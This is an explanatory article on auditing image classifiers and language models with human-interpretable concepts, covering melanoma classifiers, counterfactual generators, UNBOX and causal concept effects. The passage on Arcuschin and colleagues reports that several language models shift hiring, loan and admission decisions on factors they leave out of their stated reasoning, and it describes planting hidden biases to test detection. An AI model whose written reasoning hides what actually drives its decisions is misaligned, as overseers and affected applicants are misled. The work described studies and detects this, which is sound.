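# Auditing AI systems with human-interpretable concepts: methods, sampling and limits

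## What a concept-level audit is and how one is set up

A concept-level audit tests how an AI system responds to properties of its inputs that people can name and recognise, such as a mole's pigmentation, a person's skin tone or the angle of a head. Auditors use the result to support or reject a claim about the system, for instance that a diagnostic tool does not depend on skin tone. Most of the published work concerns image classifiers, which assign each image to one of a fixed set of classes.

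A dermatology study shows what such tests look for. Clinicians often mark a suspicious mole with gentian violet, a surgical ink. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) examined whether the ink affects a neural network approved in Europe as a medical device for recognising melanoma, a skin cancer. They took magnified photographs of 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, first without the ink and then with it. Without ink, the network raised false alarms on 17 of the benign moles, so its specificity, the share of benign moles it correctly cleared, was 84.1%. With ink, false alarms rose to 58 and specificity fell to 45.8%. When Winkler and colleagues cropped the photographs to show only the lesion, there were three false alarms.

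The usual summary figures would have shown little of this. Sensitivity, the share of melanomas that the network catches, even improved with the ink, from 95.7% to 100%. The area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen melanoma scores higher than a randomly chosen benign mole, fell only from 0.969 to 0.922. The ink raised the scores of both benign and malignant lesions, so their ranking changed little, but the network's fixed alarm threshold was now too low. Winkler and colleagues suggest that this may have happened because ink was more common in the melanoma photographs among the network's more than 120,000 training images.

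Unlike concept-level audits, clinical accuracy trials count correct diagnoses among enrolled patients. The ASCO Post's *AI Shows Dermatologist Level Accuracy in Melanoma Diagnosis but Needs Validation* covers a review of 11 prospective studies, with more than 2,500 patients, that compared dermatologists with AI. A network can do well in such studies and still react to ink on the skin if few of the patients had any.

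### Audits, scores and access

*Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) defines an audit as a structured process that compares an entity's behaviour with predefined standards, regulations or norms. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) also requires independence, and notes that outsiders tend not to regard a company's internal audits as credible. Machine-learning researchers often use the word more loosely. In *Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues, 2021), it means finding out, before deployment, when and how a model is likely to fail.

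Mökander also separates technology audits, which examine a system's outputs for different inputs, from process audits, which examine the provider's governance and quality management. Concept-level audits are technology audits. They descend most directly from the audit studies of the social sciences. Mökander recounts one in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés, varying only whether the applicant's name sounded white or Black. The white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks. Concept-level audits often apply the same method to photographs, although changing only one thing in a photograph is far harder than changing a name on a résumé.

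The auditor usually measures the classifier's logit, the raw score for a class before the model turns it into a probability. For a classifier with two classes, a logit z corresponds to the probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), so a logit of 0 means 50% and a logit of 3 means about 95%. Auditors prefer logits because probabilities near 0 and 1 barely change even when the logit changes a lot. A rise in the logit from 5 to 8 moves the probability only from 99.3% to 99.97%, so an auditor looking only at probabilities would mistake a strong response for a negligible one.

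How much an auditor can measure depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also read the model's weights, internal activations and gradients, which show how the output changes with a very small change in an input or activation. Bharadhwaj and colleagues associate a thorough audit with black-box access because it keeps the model's builders separate from its testers, but they give up that separation because their own method needs access to the model's internals.

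Many audits use a second model, a generative model that produces or edits images, to make versions of a picture that differ in a chosen respect. An altered version is called a counterfactual when it is made to find out what the classifier's output would have been if something had been different. Many generative models use a latent space, a compressed numerical code for images. Sometimes, though not always, one number in the code controls one nameable property, such as the direction of a face, and the auditor can turn the head by changing that number.

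### Why pixels are a poor unit

An auditor could in principle determine how the score depends on each of the 49,152 numbers in a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, but the findings would not carry over to other images because a pixel position has no constant meaning. The same position may fall on the lesion in one photograph and on a hair or healthy skin in the next. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports a similar argument by Kim and colleagues, that most models operate on features, such as pixel values, that do not correspond to the concepts people think in. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, adds that people can convey most concepts through examples or words but often not through pixel scores, even scores summed over whole regions. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Kim and colleagues address this problem by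 having the analyst define a concept with example images, which can be collected after the model has been trained.

Heatmaps, the most common pixel-based explanation, colour each part of an image by its influence on the output. *CRAFT* (2023), which proposes a method for extracting concepts from a network, argues that a heatmap shows where the network is responding but not what it is responding to. This hardly mattered in the skin-marking study, because the heatmaps pointed to the blue markings and there was little else there for the network to respond to. A heatmap that highlights the lesion itself is much less informative. It fits a response to the lesion's colour, border, pigment pattern or size equally well, and a dermatologist will be tempted to assume that the network uses whichever feature dermatologists use. *CRAFT* warns of this confirmation bias and cites experiments in which heatmaps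 gave people little or no help.

For some networks, researchers can prove that the predicted class stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount ε. But Bharadhwaj and colleagues point out that turning the head by only 5° changes the pixels a great deal. Along the outline of the face, background replaces skin, and the pixels there may change by most of the brightness range. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the turned face, even though it looks almost the same to a person.

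Raising ε does not solve the problem, because pixel distance does not match what people regard as a small change. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.5, a uniformly grey image with every pixel at 0.5 lies within ε of every possible image. A classifier with this guarantee for all images would have to give them all the same class as the grey one, which would make it useless.

Pixel tests are still useful. A guarantee for small ε is the right tool against an attacker who alters an image imperceptibly, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that such methods scale better to modern networks than older forms of formal verification. Heatmaps are good at locating things, and *CRAFT* itself projects its concepts back onto the image to find where they occur. A heatmap can also suggest a hypothesis for a better test to check. In the skin-marking study, that test compared the same lesions with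 and without ink.

### Six decisions

Anyone setting up a concept-level audit has to decide six things: the claim, the person whose concern it serves, the definition of the concept, the instrument, the cases, and the rule that decides the outcome. These decisions depend on one another, and a weak choice early is hard to fix later.

An audit starts with a claim that evidence could refute. "If the pigmentation of a lesion goes from absent to irregular and all else stays the same, the melanoma logit rises" specifies an output, a direction and a comparison, whereas "The classifier relies on the right features" is too vague. The kind of claim determines the evidence needed. A claim about an average response needs an average over many cases, and a claim that specificity stays above some limit when there is ink on the skin needs a count of errors. Testing a handful of angles is not enough to show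 that accuracy exceeds 95% at every head angle up to a given limit, which is the sort of specification Bharadhwaj and colleagues have in mind.

Next comes the stakeholder, meaning anyone who uses, regulates, builds or is affected by the system. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, offer a typology for this purpose. They distinguish formal knowledge, which people acquire through long education, from instrumental knowledge, which comes from using tools, and from personal knowledge, which comes from lived experience. Each of these may concern machine learning, the domain of the data or the wider social setting. Needs form a separate part of the typology. Beneath the broad goals of understanding and trusting a model lie seven objectives, among them complying with regulations, justifying an action to others and contesting a decision, and beneath those lie concrete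 tasks such as detecting discriminatory behaviour. For a melanoma classifier, the typology leads to questions as different as these:

| Stakeholder | Relevant knowledge | Objective | Question about the classifier | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Personal: own skin, own history, how the photograph came about | Contest a result | Would my result have been different without the ink? | Altered versions of this patient's own photograph |
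| Doctor | Formal and instrumental: diagnostic criteria, experience with other devices | Decide how much weight to give the score, and justify that to the patient | Does the score rise with irregular pigmentation, as my own suspicion does? | Average response over many lesions like those in the clinic |
| Regulator | Formal: law and technical standards | Check compliance | Does specificity stay above the required limit for every skin tone? | Error rates for each group, set against the limit |

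A patient who disputes one result gets little help from an average over thousands of lesions, while a regulator needs more than a single altered photograph. Regulators also have to look beyond outputs because the EU AI Act, as Verma and colleagues describe it, sets duties for high-risk systems that cover risk management, data governance, documentation and logs. A concept-level audit could supply only part of that evidence. Suresh and colleagues caution against assuming that a person's role determines their needs. Patients may be the first to notice an error that developers should repair, and activists may want the same test cases as engineers. Of the kinds of knowledge that Suresh and colleagues coded in 58 papers, personal knowledge came up least often.

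The doctor's question can illustrate the remaining decisions, because *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that fits it closely. The researchers audited classifiers they had built themselves, not a commercial product. They took their concepts from the 7-point checklist, which dermatologists use to score seven structures in a magnified image of a lesion. The checklist treats irregular blotches of pigment as a minor criterion and an atypical pigment network as a major one, so the doctor has an expectation to compare the classifier against.

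"Irregular pigmentation" then needs an operational definition, a procedure that assigns a value to every image. Rahman and colleagues score pigmentation 0 when it is absent, 0.5 when it is regular and 1 when it is irregular. Comparing 0 with 1 therefore combines two questions, whether pigmentation is present and whether it is irregular, and the doctor mainly cares about the second. A model trained on experts' labels for a different collection scored the large image collection behind the audit, so in practice the concept means whatever that model detects. Rahman and colleagues tested a second, separately trained scoring model on expert-labelled images from another centre. It reached an AUC of 0.58 for telling an atypical from a typical pigment network, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. They could not check pigmentation this way because the experts at that centre had not scored it.

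The instrument either measures the concept or changes it. In the skin-marking study it was a pen. Rahman and colleagues use a diffusion model, a generative model that starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until an image emerges. Theirs takes seven numbers as input, one for each concept on the checklist. To test pigmentation they raise that number from 0 to 1 and hold constant the other six, the starting noise and the target for overall colour. If z_i(0) and z_i(1) are the classifier's logits for the i-th case at the two ends, the estimated concept effect over n cases is

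Δ = (1/n) · Σ [z_i(1) − z_i(0)].

Black-box access is enough for this, provided that the outputs include the scores and not just the final class. The weakness of the method is that the image may change in the six other respects even when those inputs are held constant. This effect is known as cross-talk, and Rahman and colleagues observed it. An auditor who distrusts generated images can instead measure pigmentation in real photographs and relate it to the scores, but this introduces confounding. If irregular pigmentation tends to occur together with another feature, a link between pigmentation and the score may be due to that other feature.

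Every audit draws its cases from some collection, called its sampling frame, and any gaps in that collection carry over to the audit. Rahman and colleagues started from the concept scores of 64 benign images and of 64 draws from 62 melanomas, all from ISIC 2020, a public set of 33,126 skin images with 584 melanomas. They also built artificial "typical" cases with extreme concept values, but these produced less realistic images, and the main analysis excludes them. The intervals around their effects describe variation among generated images for a given classifier, not variation among patients, which the doctor would want to know before relying on the result.

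The last part of the setup is the rule that turns measurements into a verdict. Mökander's definition of auditing presupposes a standard set in advance. This is also practical, because with seven concepts and several ways of measuring each, some result will look striking by chance. For a group of 15 melanoma classifiers, Rahman and colleagues fixed a rule in their code before the run. The interval for the pigmentation effect had to be above zero for both the benign and the melanoma cases in at least 12 classifiers, and the effect had to be the largest on average among the four concepts that their generator controlled best. The interval was above zero in all 15 classifiers.

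They published a digital fingerprint of the rule's text but acknowledged that a fingerprint cannot prove when the text was written and that no outside registry held it. For the doctor, the content of the rule matters more than its date. An effect above zero means that the score rises with the pigmentation setting. A stricter test would check whether the score rises as much as a dermatologist's suspicion would, but that requires a benchmark from dermatologists, which this rule does not contain.

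### Four approaches and where they part

Researchers obtain evidence about concepts in four ways. They can generate altered images that change the classifier's output and have people name what changed in the images, as dermatologists did in an audit of five skin-lesion classifiers. They can choose a concept beforehand, change it in the input and measure the response, as Rahman and colleagues do. They can leave the inputs as they are, measure the concept in real images or look for it in the model's internal activations, and relate it to the output. Finally, they can seek a proof by computing a bound on the output for a whole range of values of a concept, such as all head angles up to some limit.

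Three questions divide these approaches. The first is which cases an audit should sample, and whether other features that vary with the concept distort its result. The second is whether an audit finds what the model uses or only something correlated with it. The third is how much a sound result establishes about the model's behaviour on untested inputs and about the product that uses the model.

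## First approach: find the concepts by looking at what changes the output

An auditor who fixes the list of concepts in advance learns only about the concepts on that list. The checklist in Rahman and colleagues' audit covers seven structures inside a lesion. If a classifier also responded to hair on the surrounding skin or to the colour of the lighting, none of the seven tests would measure that.

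Some well-known failures in medical imaging involved features that a radiologist would have had no reason to list as signs of the condition. In a doctoral dissertation, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, DeGrave (2024) describes a pneumonia detector that relied on the patient's hospital, which it inferred from the left and right markers on the X-ray. Systems for detecting a collapsed lung responded to chest drains, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis.

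For some tasks, nobody could write the list of concepts. Neural networks can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which ophthalmologists find hard, and a patient's race from X-rays and other scans, which to DeGrave's knowledge no physician has done. Other researchers looked for a confounder that would explain the race predictions and found no clear answer.

In the first approach, the auditor makes altered images that change the classifier's answer, and people then describe what is different about them. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, applied this to five melanoma classifiers, with dermatologists describing the differences. Their preprint, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, and a revised text in DeGrave's dissertation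 explain the method in detail. Google Research's *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* describes a related framework for eye photographs and chest X-rays, in which researchers freeze a classifier and use it to guide the training of an image generator called StylEx.

### Training a generator against a classifier

DeGrave and colleagues first tried three kinds of heatmap on one of the classifiers, but learned little from the heatmaps except that the classifier might be responding to the lesion. They then turned to generative adversarial networks, in which a generator that alters images trains against a discriminator that tries to tell the altered images from real ones. They modified an existing technique, Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration, which adds the audited classifier to this training.

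They divide the classifier's output, a number between 0 and 1, into ten equal bins. The generator G takes a real image x and a target bin c, and returns an altered image G(x, c). Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

L = L_GAN + 3 · L_rec + L_f

The first term, L_GAN, is small when the discriminator classifies the altered image as real. The last, L_f, is small when the classifier's output for the altered image is near the middle of the target bin. L_rec is small when G(x, c₀) and G(G(x, c), c₀) are both nearly identical to x, where c₀ is the bin that contains the classifier's output for x. The second expression is the result of altering the image and then altering it back. Without L_f, the changes could be unrelated to the classifier. Without L_GAN, the generator could add faint noise that shifts the classifier's output but means nothing to a person. Without L_rec, it could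 return a picture of a different lesion.

DeGrave and colleagues chose the weight of 3 by eye. The original technique used 100, and they lowered it step by step until they could see the changes and still recognise the lesion.

For the audit, they set the generator to the lowest and highest bins (outputs of about 0.05 and 0.95) to produce a "benign" and a "malignant" version of each lesion. They compared these two versions with each other rather than with the original photograph, because a generator may leave some trace, such as a slight blur, on everything it produces. A trace in both versions would not show up as a difference between them.

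The training uses the classifier's gradients, so the method requires white-box access. This restricted the choice of systems, because the developers of some prominent ones declined to share their weights. The training is also slow. DeGrave and colleagues trained ten generators, one for each combination of classifier and image collection (there were two collections), and each took between a week and a month on one graphics card.

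DeGrave and colleagues' main modification was to make the discriminator compare altered images with real images of every kind. In the original technique, it compares an altered image only with real images that receive the same output from the classifier. This rewards the generator for copying anything common in those images, including features that the classifier ignores. To test the change, they trained a classifier on ordinary skin images and then added a red dot to the corner of every melanoma image in the generator's training data. The classifier was unlikely to depend on the dot, because its own training images had none. The original generator altered the dot anyway, which would have misled an auditor, while the modified one left it unchanged.

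DeGrave and colleagues conclude that every attribute that differs within a pair matters to the classifier. The red dot supports this only partly, because a generator can leave a dot unchanged without making the picture less realistic, but it may be unable to darken a lesion realistically without also darkening the skin around it. They acknowledge in the preprint that the generators may entangle features with different physical origins, such as skin tone and lighting.

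A generator can also show only the changes it is able to draw. DeGrave notes that networks of this design have trouble with large changes of shape, so the method could miss a classifier's dependence on lesion size. The generator is also unlikely to show sutures and other rare features. Finally, the loss doesn't reward it for showing every change that would work, since one sufficient set of changes is enough to reach the target bin. The absence of a feature from the results is therefore weak evidence that the classifier ignores it. DeGrave accepts the first two limits but replies that the method still shows far more than heatmaps do, particularly for features that overlap or spread over the whole image. It is also somewhat reassuring that when the researchers trained new generators for one classifier, the main differences between the benign and malignant versions stayed the same.

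### From remarks to counts

The lesion images came from two collections. ISIC 2019 contains dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument, and Fitzpatrick17k contains ordinary clinical photographs. DeGrave and colleagues kept only melanomas and benign lesions that resemble them, which left 20,260 images from ISIC and 889 from Fitzpatrick17k. ISIC's diagnoses are more reliable, but its images show mostly light skin.

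Two board-certified dermatologists, each with six years of experience, examined pairs made from 100 of the ISIC images and 92 of the Fitzpatrick17k images. An image qualified only if, for all five classifiers, its two versions fell on opposite sides of the decision threshold and neither dermatologist saw disturbing artefacts in them. This gave 192 pairs per classifier, or 960 in total. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so all 960 would have taken each dermatologist about 24 hours.

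For each pair of images, the dermatologists first said which looked more like a melanoma. Then they typed in every difference they noticed and its direction, for example that image A had more prominent skin lines than image B. After each dermatologist had read 100 pairs, the team pooled the remarks and grouped those that meant the same thing. "Skin lines more prominent" and "more skin lines" both became "prominence of skin grooves". From then on, the dermatologists could pick from a menu of these terms or type in new ones.

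Each combination of classifier, attribute and direction then gets a score, which is the share of all readings in which a dermatologist remarked on that attribute in that direction. For example, if one dermatologist finds the lesion darker in the malignant version in 60 of 100 pairs and the other dermatologist does so in 40, the score is 100 out of 200 readings, or 0.5. If this score is more than twice the score for the opposite direction, the attribute counts as pointing towards malignancy.

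Such a score measures how often people noticed a difference, whereas a concept effect measures how far the output moves, and the two can differ widely. A subtle change that shifts the output a lot may get a low score because the readers overlook it. An attribute that only a few lesions have will also get a low score, even if it strongly affects the classifier's output. For this reason, DeGrave and colleagues treat the scores as a rough guide.

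The dermatologists may also have named what they expected to see. To guard against this, DeGrave and colleagues had the two dermatologists work independently, showed them the pairs in random order, and did not tell them which version was which or which classifier was involved. But for most of the classifiers, the dermatologists tended to agree with the classifier about which image looked malignant, so they could often have guessed which version was which. They were also asked about melanoma just before they listed the differences, which may have brought the textbook signs to mind.

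The two readers' expectations cannot explain everything they wrote, because they also recorded features of the surrounding skin that DeGrave and colleagues found no support for in the dermatological literature. The researchers had included the free-text entry to allow such discoveries. They acknowledge, however, that people may fail to notice or describe patterns that only a machine uses, and that other experts might have attended to different features or grouped the remarks differently. The two readers usually agreed on whether an attribute differed and in which direction, but not on how often, so the researchers advise against fine comparisons between scores.

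Another weakness is that the readings of the first 100 pairs supplied the vocabulary and were also counted in the totals, so the readers' findings were not confirmed on a fresh set of pairs.

### What the five classifiers responded to

Two of the five classifiers came from smartphone apps in use, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD). DeGrave and colleagues extracted the networks from the apps' Android installation files. The other three came from research, although a later version of one, ModelDerm, has European approval. The table lists what stood out for each classifier, in addition to the attributes they shared.

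| Classifier | What it is | Training images | What stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Reproduction of a prominent academic classifier, with the original training data | Dermoscopic and clinical | Atypical pigment networks raised the output; pinker images lowered it |
| ModelDerm 2018 | Academic classifier; a later version has European approval | Clinical | Textured background skin lowered the output; often disagreed with dermatologists |
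| Scanoma | Commercial smartphone app | Unpublished | Atypical pigment networks and pinker images raised the output; textured background skin lowered it |
| SSCD | Smartphone app | Unpublished | Atypical pigment networks raised the output; white spots and prominent pores also differed |
| SIIM-ISIC | Smaller remake of the winner of a 2020 competition | Dermoscopic | Blue-white veil and darker background skin raised the output; a pink tint differed in 42% of dermoscopic pairs |

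Lesion pigmentation ranked first for every classifier and both kinds of image. The dermatologists noted a darker lesion in most pairs, and the darker version was usually the malignant one, as a dermatologist would expect. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, which its developers had not trained it on. All five classifiers also tended to give more malignant outputs to lesions with more colours, which again agrees with medical practice.

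The classifiers differed more in how they used the surrounding skin. Brown spots on it were associated with malignant outputs for some classifiers and benign outputs for others. Hair was usually associated with benign outputs in dermoscopic images, but sometimes with malignant ones in clinical photographs. Some features of the skin may be relevant to diagnosis. Brown spots can indicate sun exposure, a risk factor for melanoma, and skin grooves may indicate where on the body a lesion lies. DeGrave and colleagues see no similar justification for the dependence on colour balance, which they attribute to differences in how people took or processed the photographs.

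Agreement with dermatologists was a poor guide to accuracy. Scanoma matched the dermatologists' judgement best on both collections, but other classifiers were better at detecting melanoma. DeGrave also tested all five on a third collection of 282 clinical photographs that could not have been in any classifier's training data, and none performed satisfactorily.

The pairs can also explain individual mistakes. Scanoma wrongly flagged a benign lesion that had dark pigment and an atypical network. The dermatologists on the team also found it worrying and would have taken a biopsy. Another of Scanoma's false alarms is harder to defend because it arose partly from a lack of texture in the surrounding skin. ModelDerm missed a melanoma but classified a version with a lighter lesion as malignant, which is the reverse of what a dermatologist would look for.

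### Checking a named change

DeGrave and colleagues could test the effect of colour directly. They shifted the colour of all 20,260 ISIC images by a fixed amount in a range of directions and compared each classifier's outputs before and after. Making the images pinker made DeepDerm's outputs more benign and Scanoma's more malignant, as the dermatologists' remarks had suggested. The largest average change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output. A camera's white balance makes the same kind of adjustment, so a different phone or lamp could change a patient's result.

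The colour test is the strongest evidence in the audit, but it covers only one attribute. DeGrave and colleagues chose colour because a formula can change it without altering anything else in the image. They knew of no reliable way to add an atypical pigment network with the same precision. For most of the other attributes, the pairs are the only evidence.

Darker background skin, for example, was the second most frequent difference in the clinical photographs and always went with malignant outputs. If it reflects skin tone, the classifiers use dark skin as a sign of malignancy. If it reflects lighting, the problem is different, although lighting may affect dark skin more because manufacturers often tune cameras for light skin. DeGrave describes a follow-up that changed image brightness in three ways, but the results depended heavily on the method and did not settle the question.

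The team's preprint states that three of the classifiers base their decisions partly on atypical pigment networks. The later dissertation says only that the altered images for those classifiers displayed such networks, which is all the evidence supports. Most pairs differ in several ways at once. If a lesion becomes darker, gains a colour and develops an atypical network, the pair shows only that the three changes together were enough to change the output. DeGrave lists as a limitation that the method gives no information about how attributes interact. Rahman and colleagues later tested one of the candidates, lesion pigmentation, with controls.

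Knowing which concept changes a classifier's output also doesn't explain why it does. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, one of the audit's senior authors, suggests that a classifier might respond to hair because its training images included a very high number of melanomas on hairy skin. That would fit the clinical photographs in which hair went with malignant outputs, but not the dermoscopic images, where it usually went with benign ones. An auditor would need the training data to test the idea, and the makers of the two apps have not published how they trained their networks.

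### Searching with words alone

*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that describes in words what each class of an image classifier responds to. It uses only the classifier's output probabilities and requires no white-box access or expert readers.

The search starts with a neutral prompt, "a picture of a random object". A text-to-image model draws the picture, and the classifier returns its probability for the class under study. The program compares this probability with a running average of earlier ones to determine whether the search is improving, and with a set target to determine how much to change the prompt. It puts both results into an instruction. One language model follows this instruction to criticize the prompt, and a second rewrites the prompt based on the criticism. After up to 1,000 rounds of about 15 seconds each, or a little over four hours,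 the program has a collection of prompts whose pictures received high probabilities.

A successful prompt may contain words that contribute nothing. The program therefore splits these prompts into single words, generates a picture for each word and keeps the five words whose pictures get the highest probabilities. Carnemolla and colleagues suggest that huskies, snow and winter clothing might all raise the output for the class "dog sled". A search that kept only its latest prompt could lose all but one of them.

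Carnemolla and colleagues tested UNBOX on 30 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, with two networks of very different design, ResNet50 and ViT-B/16. They measured how closely the five words matched the name of the class. UNBOX scored 0.64 for ResNet50 and 0.49 for ViT-B/16, against 0.03 for random words. CLIPDissect, an older white-box method that needs the network's weights and a set of images, scored 0.77 and 0.27. When they instead compared the words with real photographs of the class, UNBOX scored 0.56 and 0.43, well below the 0.66 and 0.63 of WWW, another white-box method.

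Similarity to the class name is an odd measure of success for an auditor. If a classifier depends on snow to recognize a dog sled, finding "snow" is more useful than finding "sled", which the auditor would expect. But "snow" would lower the score because it is less similar to the name "dog sled".

A test on Waterbirds comes closer to an audit. This collection of images, made by pasting birds onto mismatched backgrounds, is a standard test for classifiers that rely on the background. The program started from "a picture of a bird", and a vision-language model described the generated pictures that the classifier scored highly. The most frequent descriptions included "branch" for land birds and "water" for waterbirds, which correctly identified the classifier's known reliance on the background. Carnemolla and colleagues used the descriptions to sort the training images and retrain the classifier,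 which then reached 88.6% accuracy on the group of images where it did worst. An outside auditor could not retrain the classifier this way without the training data.

An image generator asked for a waterbird will probably draw water whether or not the classifier responds to it, so "water" could top the list simply because it is in most of the pictures. In Waterbirds the answer was known beforehand, but with an unfamiliar classifier the auditor would have to compare pictures of the same bird with and without water to check whether water affects the output.

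### Letting a language model propose the concepts

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, combine automatic discovery with paired comparisons of this kind. They audit language models that make yes-or-no decisions about people, and their method needs only black-box access. They look for what they call unverbalized biases, which are factors that shift a model's decisions but that the model does not cite in its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). They use "bias" for any systematic shift, fair or unfair.

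The program first sorts the inputs, such as loan applications, into ten groups of similar content and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30 inputs, but not the audited model's answers, and proposes concepts that might affect a decision. For each concept, it also writes instructions for adding the concept to an input and for removing it. The program uses these instructions to produce two versions of each application. Another language model then checks whether the versions differ in anything besides the intended concept. This check removed 42% of the candidate concepts.

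The program also drops a concept if the audited model cites it as a reason in its chain of thought in more than 30% of its answers to the original inputs. Later it applies the same limit to the pairs in which the decision changed. Mentioning a concept only to dismiss it still counts as citing it.

The remaining concepts go through rounds of testing, with 20 inputs from each group in the first round and twice as many in each round after that. The statistical test is McNemar's, which considers only the pairs with two different decisions. Let b be the number of pairs in which the model accepts the version with the concept and rejects the other, and c the number in which it does the reverse. If the concept had no effect, b and c should be about equal. The usual test statistic is

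χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

With b = 130 and c = 70, the test statistic is 18, and chance alone would produce a value that large only about twice in 100,000 trials. The effect size is (b − c)/n, where n is the number of all pairs, including those with no change. With 2,000 pairs, the acceptance rate would shift by 3 percentage points.

Because the program tests many concepts and looks at the data repeatedly, it needs a stricter threshold than the customary 0.05. It divides 0.05 by the number of concepts that enter testing, the Bonferroni correction. To stop early for success, a concept must meet an even lower limit set by the O'Brien-Fleming rule:

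α_s = 2 · [1 − Φ(z / √t)]

Here t is the share of the inputs used so far, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the value that corresponds to the corrected threshold. With 50 concepts, the corrected threshold is 0.001 and z is about 3.29. Halfway through the inputs, the program stops testing a concept early if its p-value is below roughly 3 in a million, and by the end the threshold rises to 0.001. The program also stops testing a concept if, after at least 25 changed decisions, its simulated chance of reaching significance is below 1%. The two stopping rules reduce the number of queries by about a third.

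Arcuschin and colleagues applied the program to seven language models from 2025, among them GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and to three kinds of decision:

| Decision | Inputs | Gender | Race or ethnicity | Newly proposed concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to interview for a job | 1,336 résumés with a job description | Five models favour women | Five models favour Black-sounding names or affiliations | Spanish ability (one model, 4.0 points) |
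| Whether to approve a loan | 2,500 synthetic applications | Five models favour women | Two models favour minority applicants | English proficiency (three models, 2.1 to 4.8 points); formal writing (two models, 3.3 and 4.4 points) |
| Whom to admit to university | 1,500 synthetic applications | Three models favour women | Four models favour minority applicants | None |

The gender and race effects in hiring agree with what Karvonen and Marks found using hand-picked concepts on the same résumés, but they are smaller, at 3 to 5 points rather than 6 to 12. The race effect is the opposite of what Bertrand and Mullainathan found among human employers. The language effects are the better argument for open-ended discovery, because an audit limited to the usual demographic categories would not have tested the effect of writing formally.

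To test how often the program misses a bias, Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases in one model through its standing instructions. In 40 cases they told the model to keep the bias out of its reasoning, and the program detected 34 of these biases and correctly identified their direction. It missed the other six because its filter wrongly flagged ordinary financial reasoning as a mention of the concept. In another 40 cases the model stated its bias openly, and the program correctly excluded all of them. In five repeated runs on one model's loan decisions, the program found a gender effect every time and an English-proficiency effect four times.

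The table leaves out factors that the models state openly, which suits a study of hidden reasoning but makes it an incomplete list of what the models respond to. The program excluded many concepts with significant effects, such as geographic proximity in hiring, because the models discussed them. The table shows no effects for Grok 4.1 Fast in university admissions, largely because the model mentions demographic details freely. An auditor who wants to know everything that affects a decision would have to turn off these filters.

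The automated method also depends on a list of concepts. A language model writes the list, and the method cannot find a bias that the model fails to propose. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest adding concepts from domain experts or refining the proposals over several generations. However, their method separates discovery from testing better than the dermatology audit did, because it draws concepts from 30 inputs and tests each one on between 766 and 2,500 inputs.

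A detected concept may not be what changed the output, because the two versions of an application may differ in more than the intended concept. A language model checks for such differences, and its ratings came within one point of human ratings 80% of the time. Arcuschin and colleagues argue that unintended differences are unlikely to explain results that recur across thousands of inputs, several datasets and models from different companies. This recurrence is some evidence against that explanation, but the same procedure produced all the altered versions, so a flaw in it could recur just as widely.

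They ask readers to treat a detected concept as a "candidate for downstream audit", and one of their examples shows why. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the application mentioned a minority religion, and it rarely gave religion as a reason. But the program sometimes wrote unlikely combinations, such as a Hindu affiliation for an applicant named Miguel Garcia, and the model may have responded partly to the unusual combination. An auditor could test this by changing the religion only in applications where either religion is plausible and checking whether the 3.7-point difference remains.

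## Second approach: choose a concept, change it and measure the response

The second approach avoids the main weakness of DeGrave and colleagues' image pairs, which differed in several features at once. The auditor picks one concept, changes only that and measures the response, as Winkler and colleagues did with a pen and Rahman and colleagues did with a diffusion model. Comparing existing images that have the concept with images that lack it takes less work but can give badly wrong results.

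Suppose a melanoma classifier gives every photograph a score of 0.2, adds 0.5 if there is a ruler in the picture, and ignores pigmentation. Darkening a lesion without changing the rest of the photograph would not change the score, so the true effect of pigmentation is 0. Suppose also that doctors mostly measure lesions that worry them, so rulers appear in 80% of the photographs of dark lesions and 20% of those of light ones. Dark lesions then score 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.60 on average, and light ones 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.30. An auditor who compares the two groups will wrongly attribute the difference of 0.30 to pigmentation.

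An auditor who had recorded which photographs contain rulers could avoid the mistake by comparing dark and light lesions that both have one, since these all score 0.7. But the auditor would have to suspect the ruler first. Changing the pigmentation leaves everything else in the photograph the same, so it also rules out the influence of features that tend to appear with dark lesions but that the auditor never thought of.

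All this assumes that the edit changes only the pigmentation. An image editor trained on photographs in which dark lesions often appear with rulers may add a ruler when it darkens a lesion. If it does so in 10% of cases, the classifier's output rises by 0.5 in those cases, and the auditor reports an average effect of 0.05 for a concept that the classifier ignores. This is an example of cross-talk. Testing more lesions would not remove the error, because the average would still converge to 0.05. However, an error of 0.05 is much smaller than one of 0.30, and an auditor can find the rulers by looking at the edited pictures.

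### The causal concept effect

The usual definition of what such an audit measures comes from Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*. For a concept C that is either present (1) or absent (0), the causal concept effect is

CaCE = E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)]

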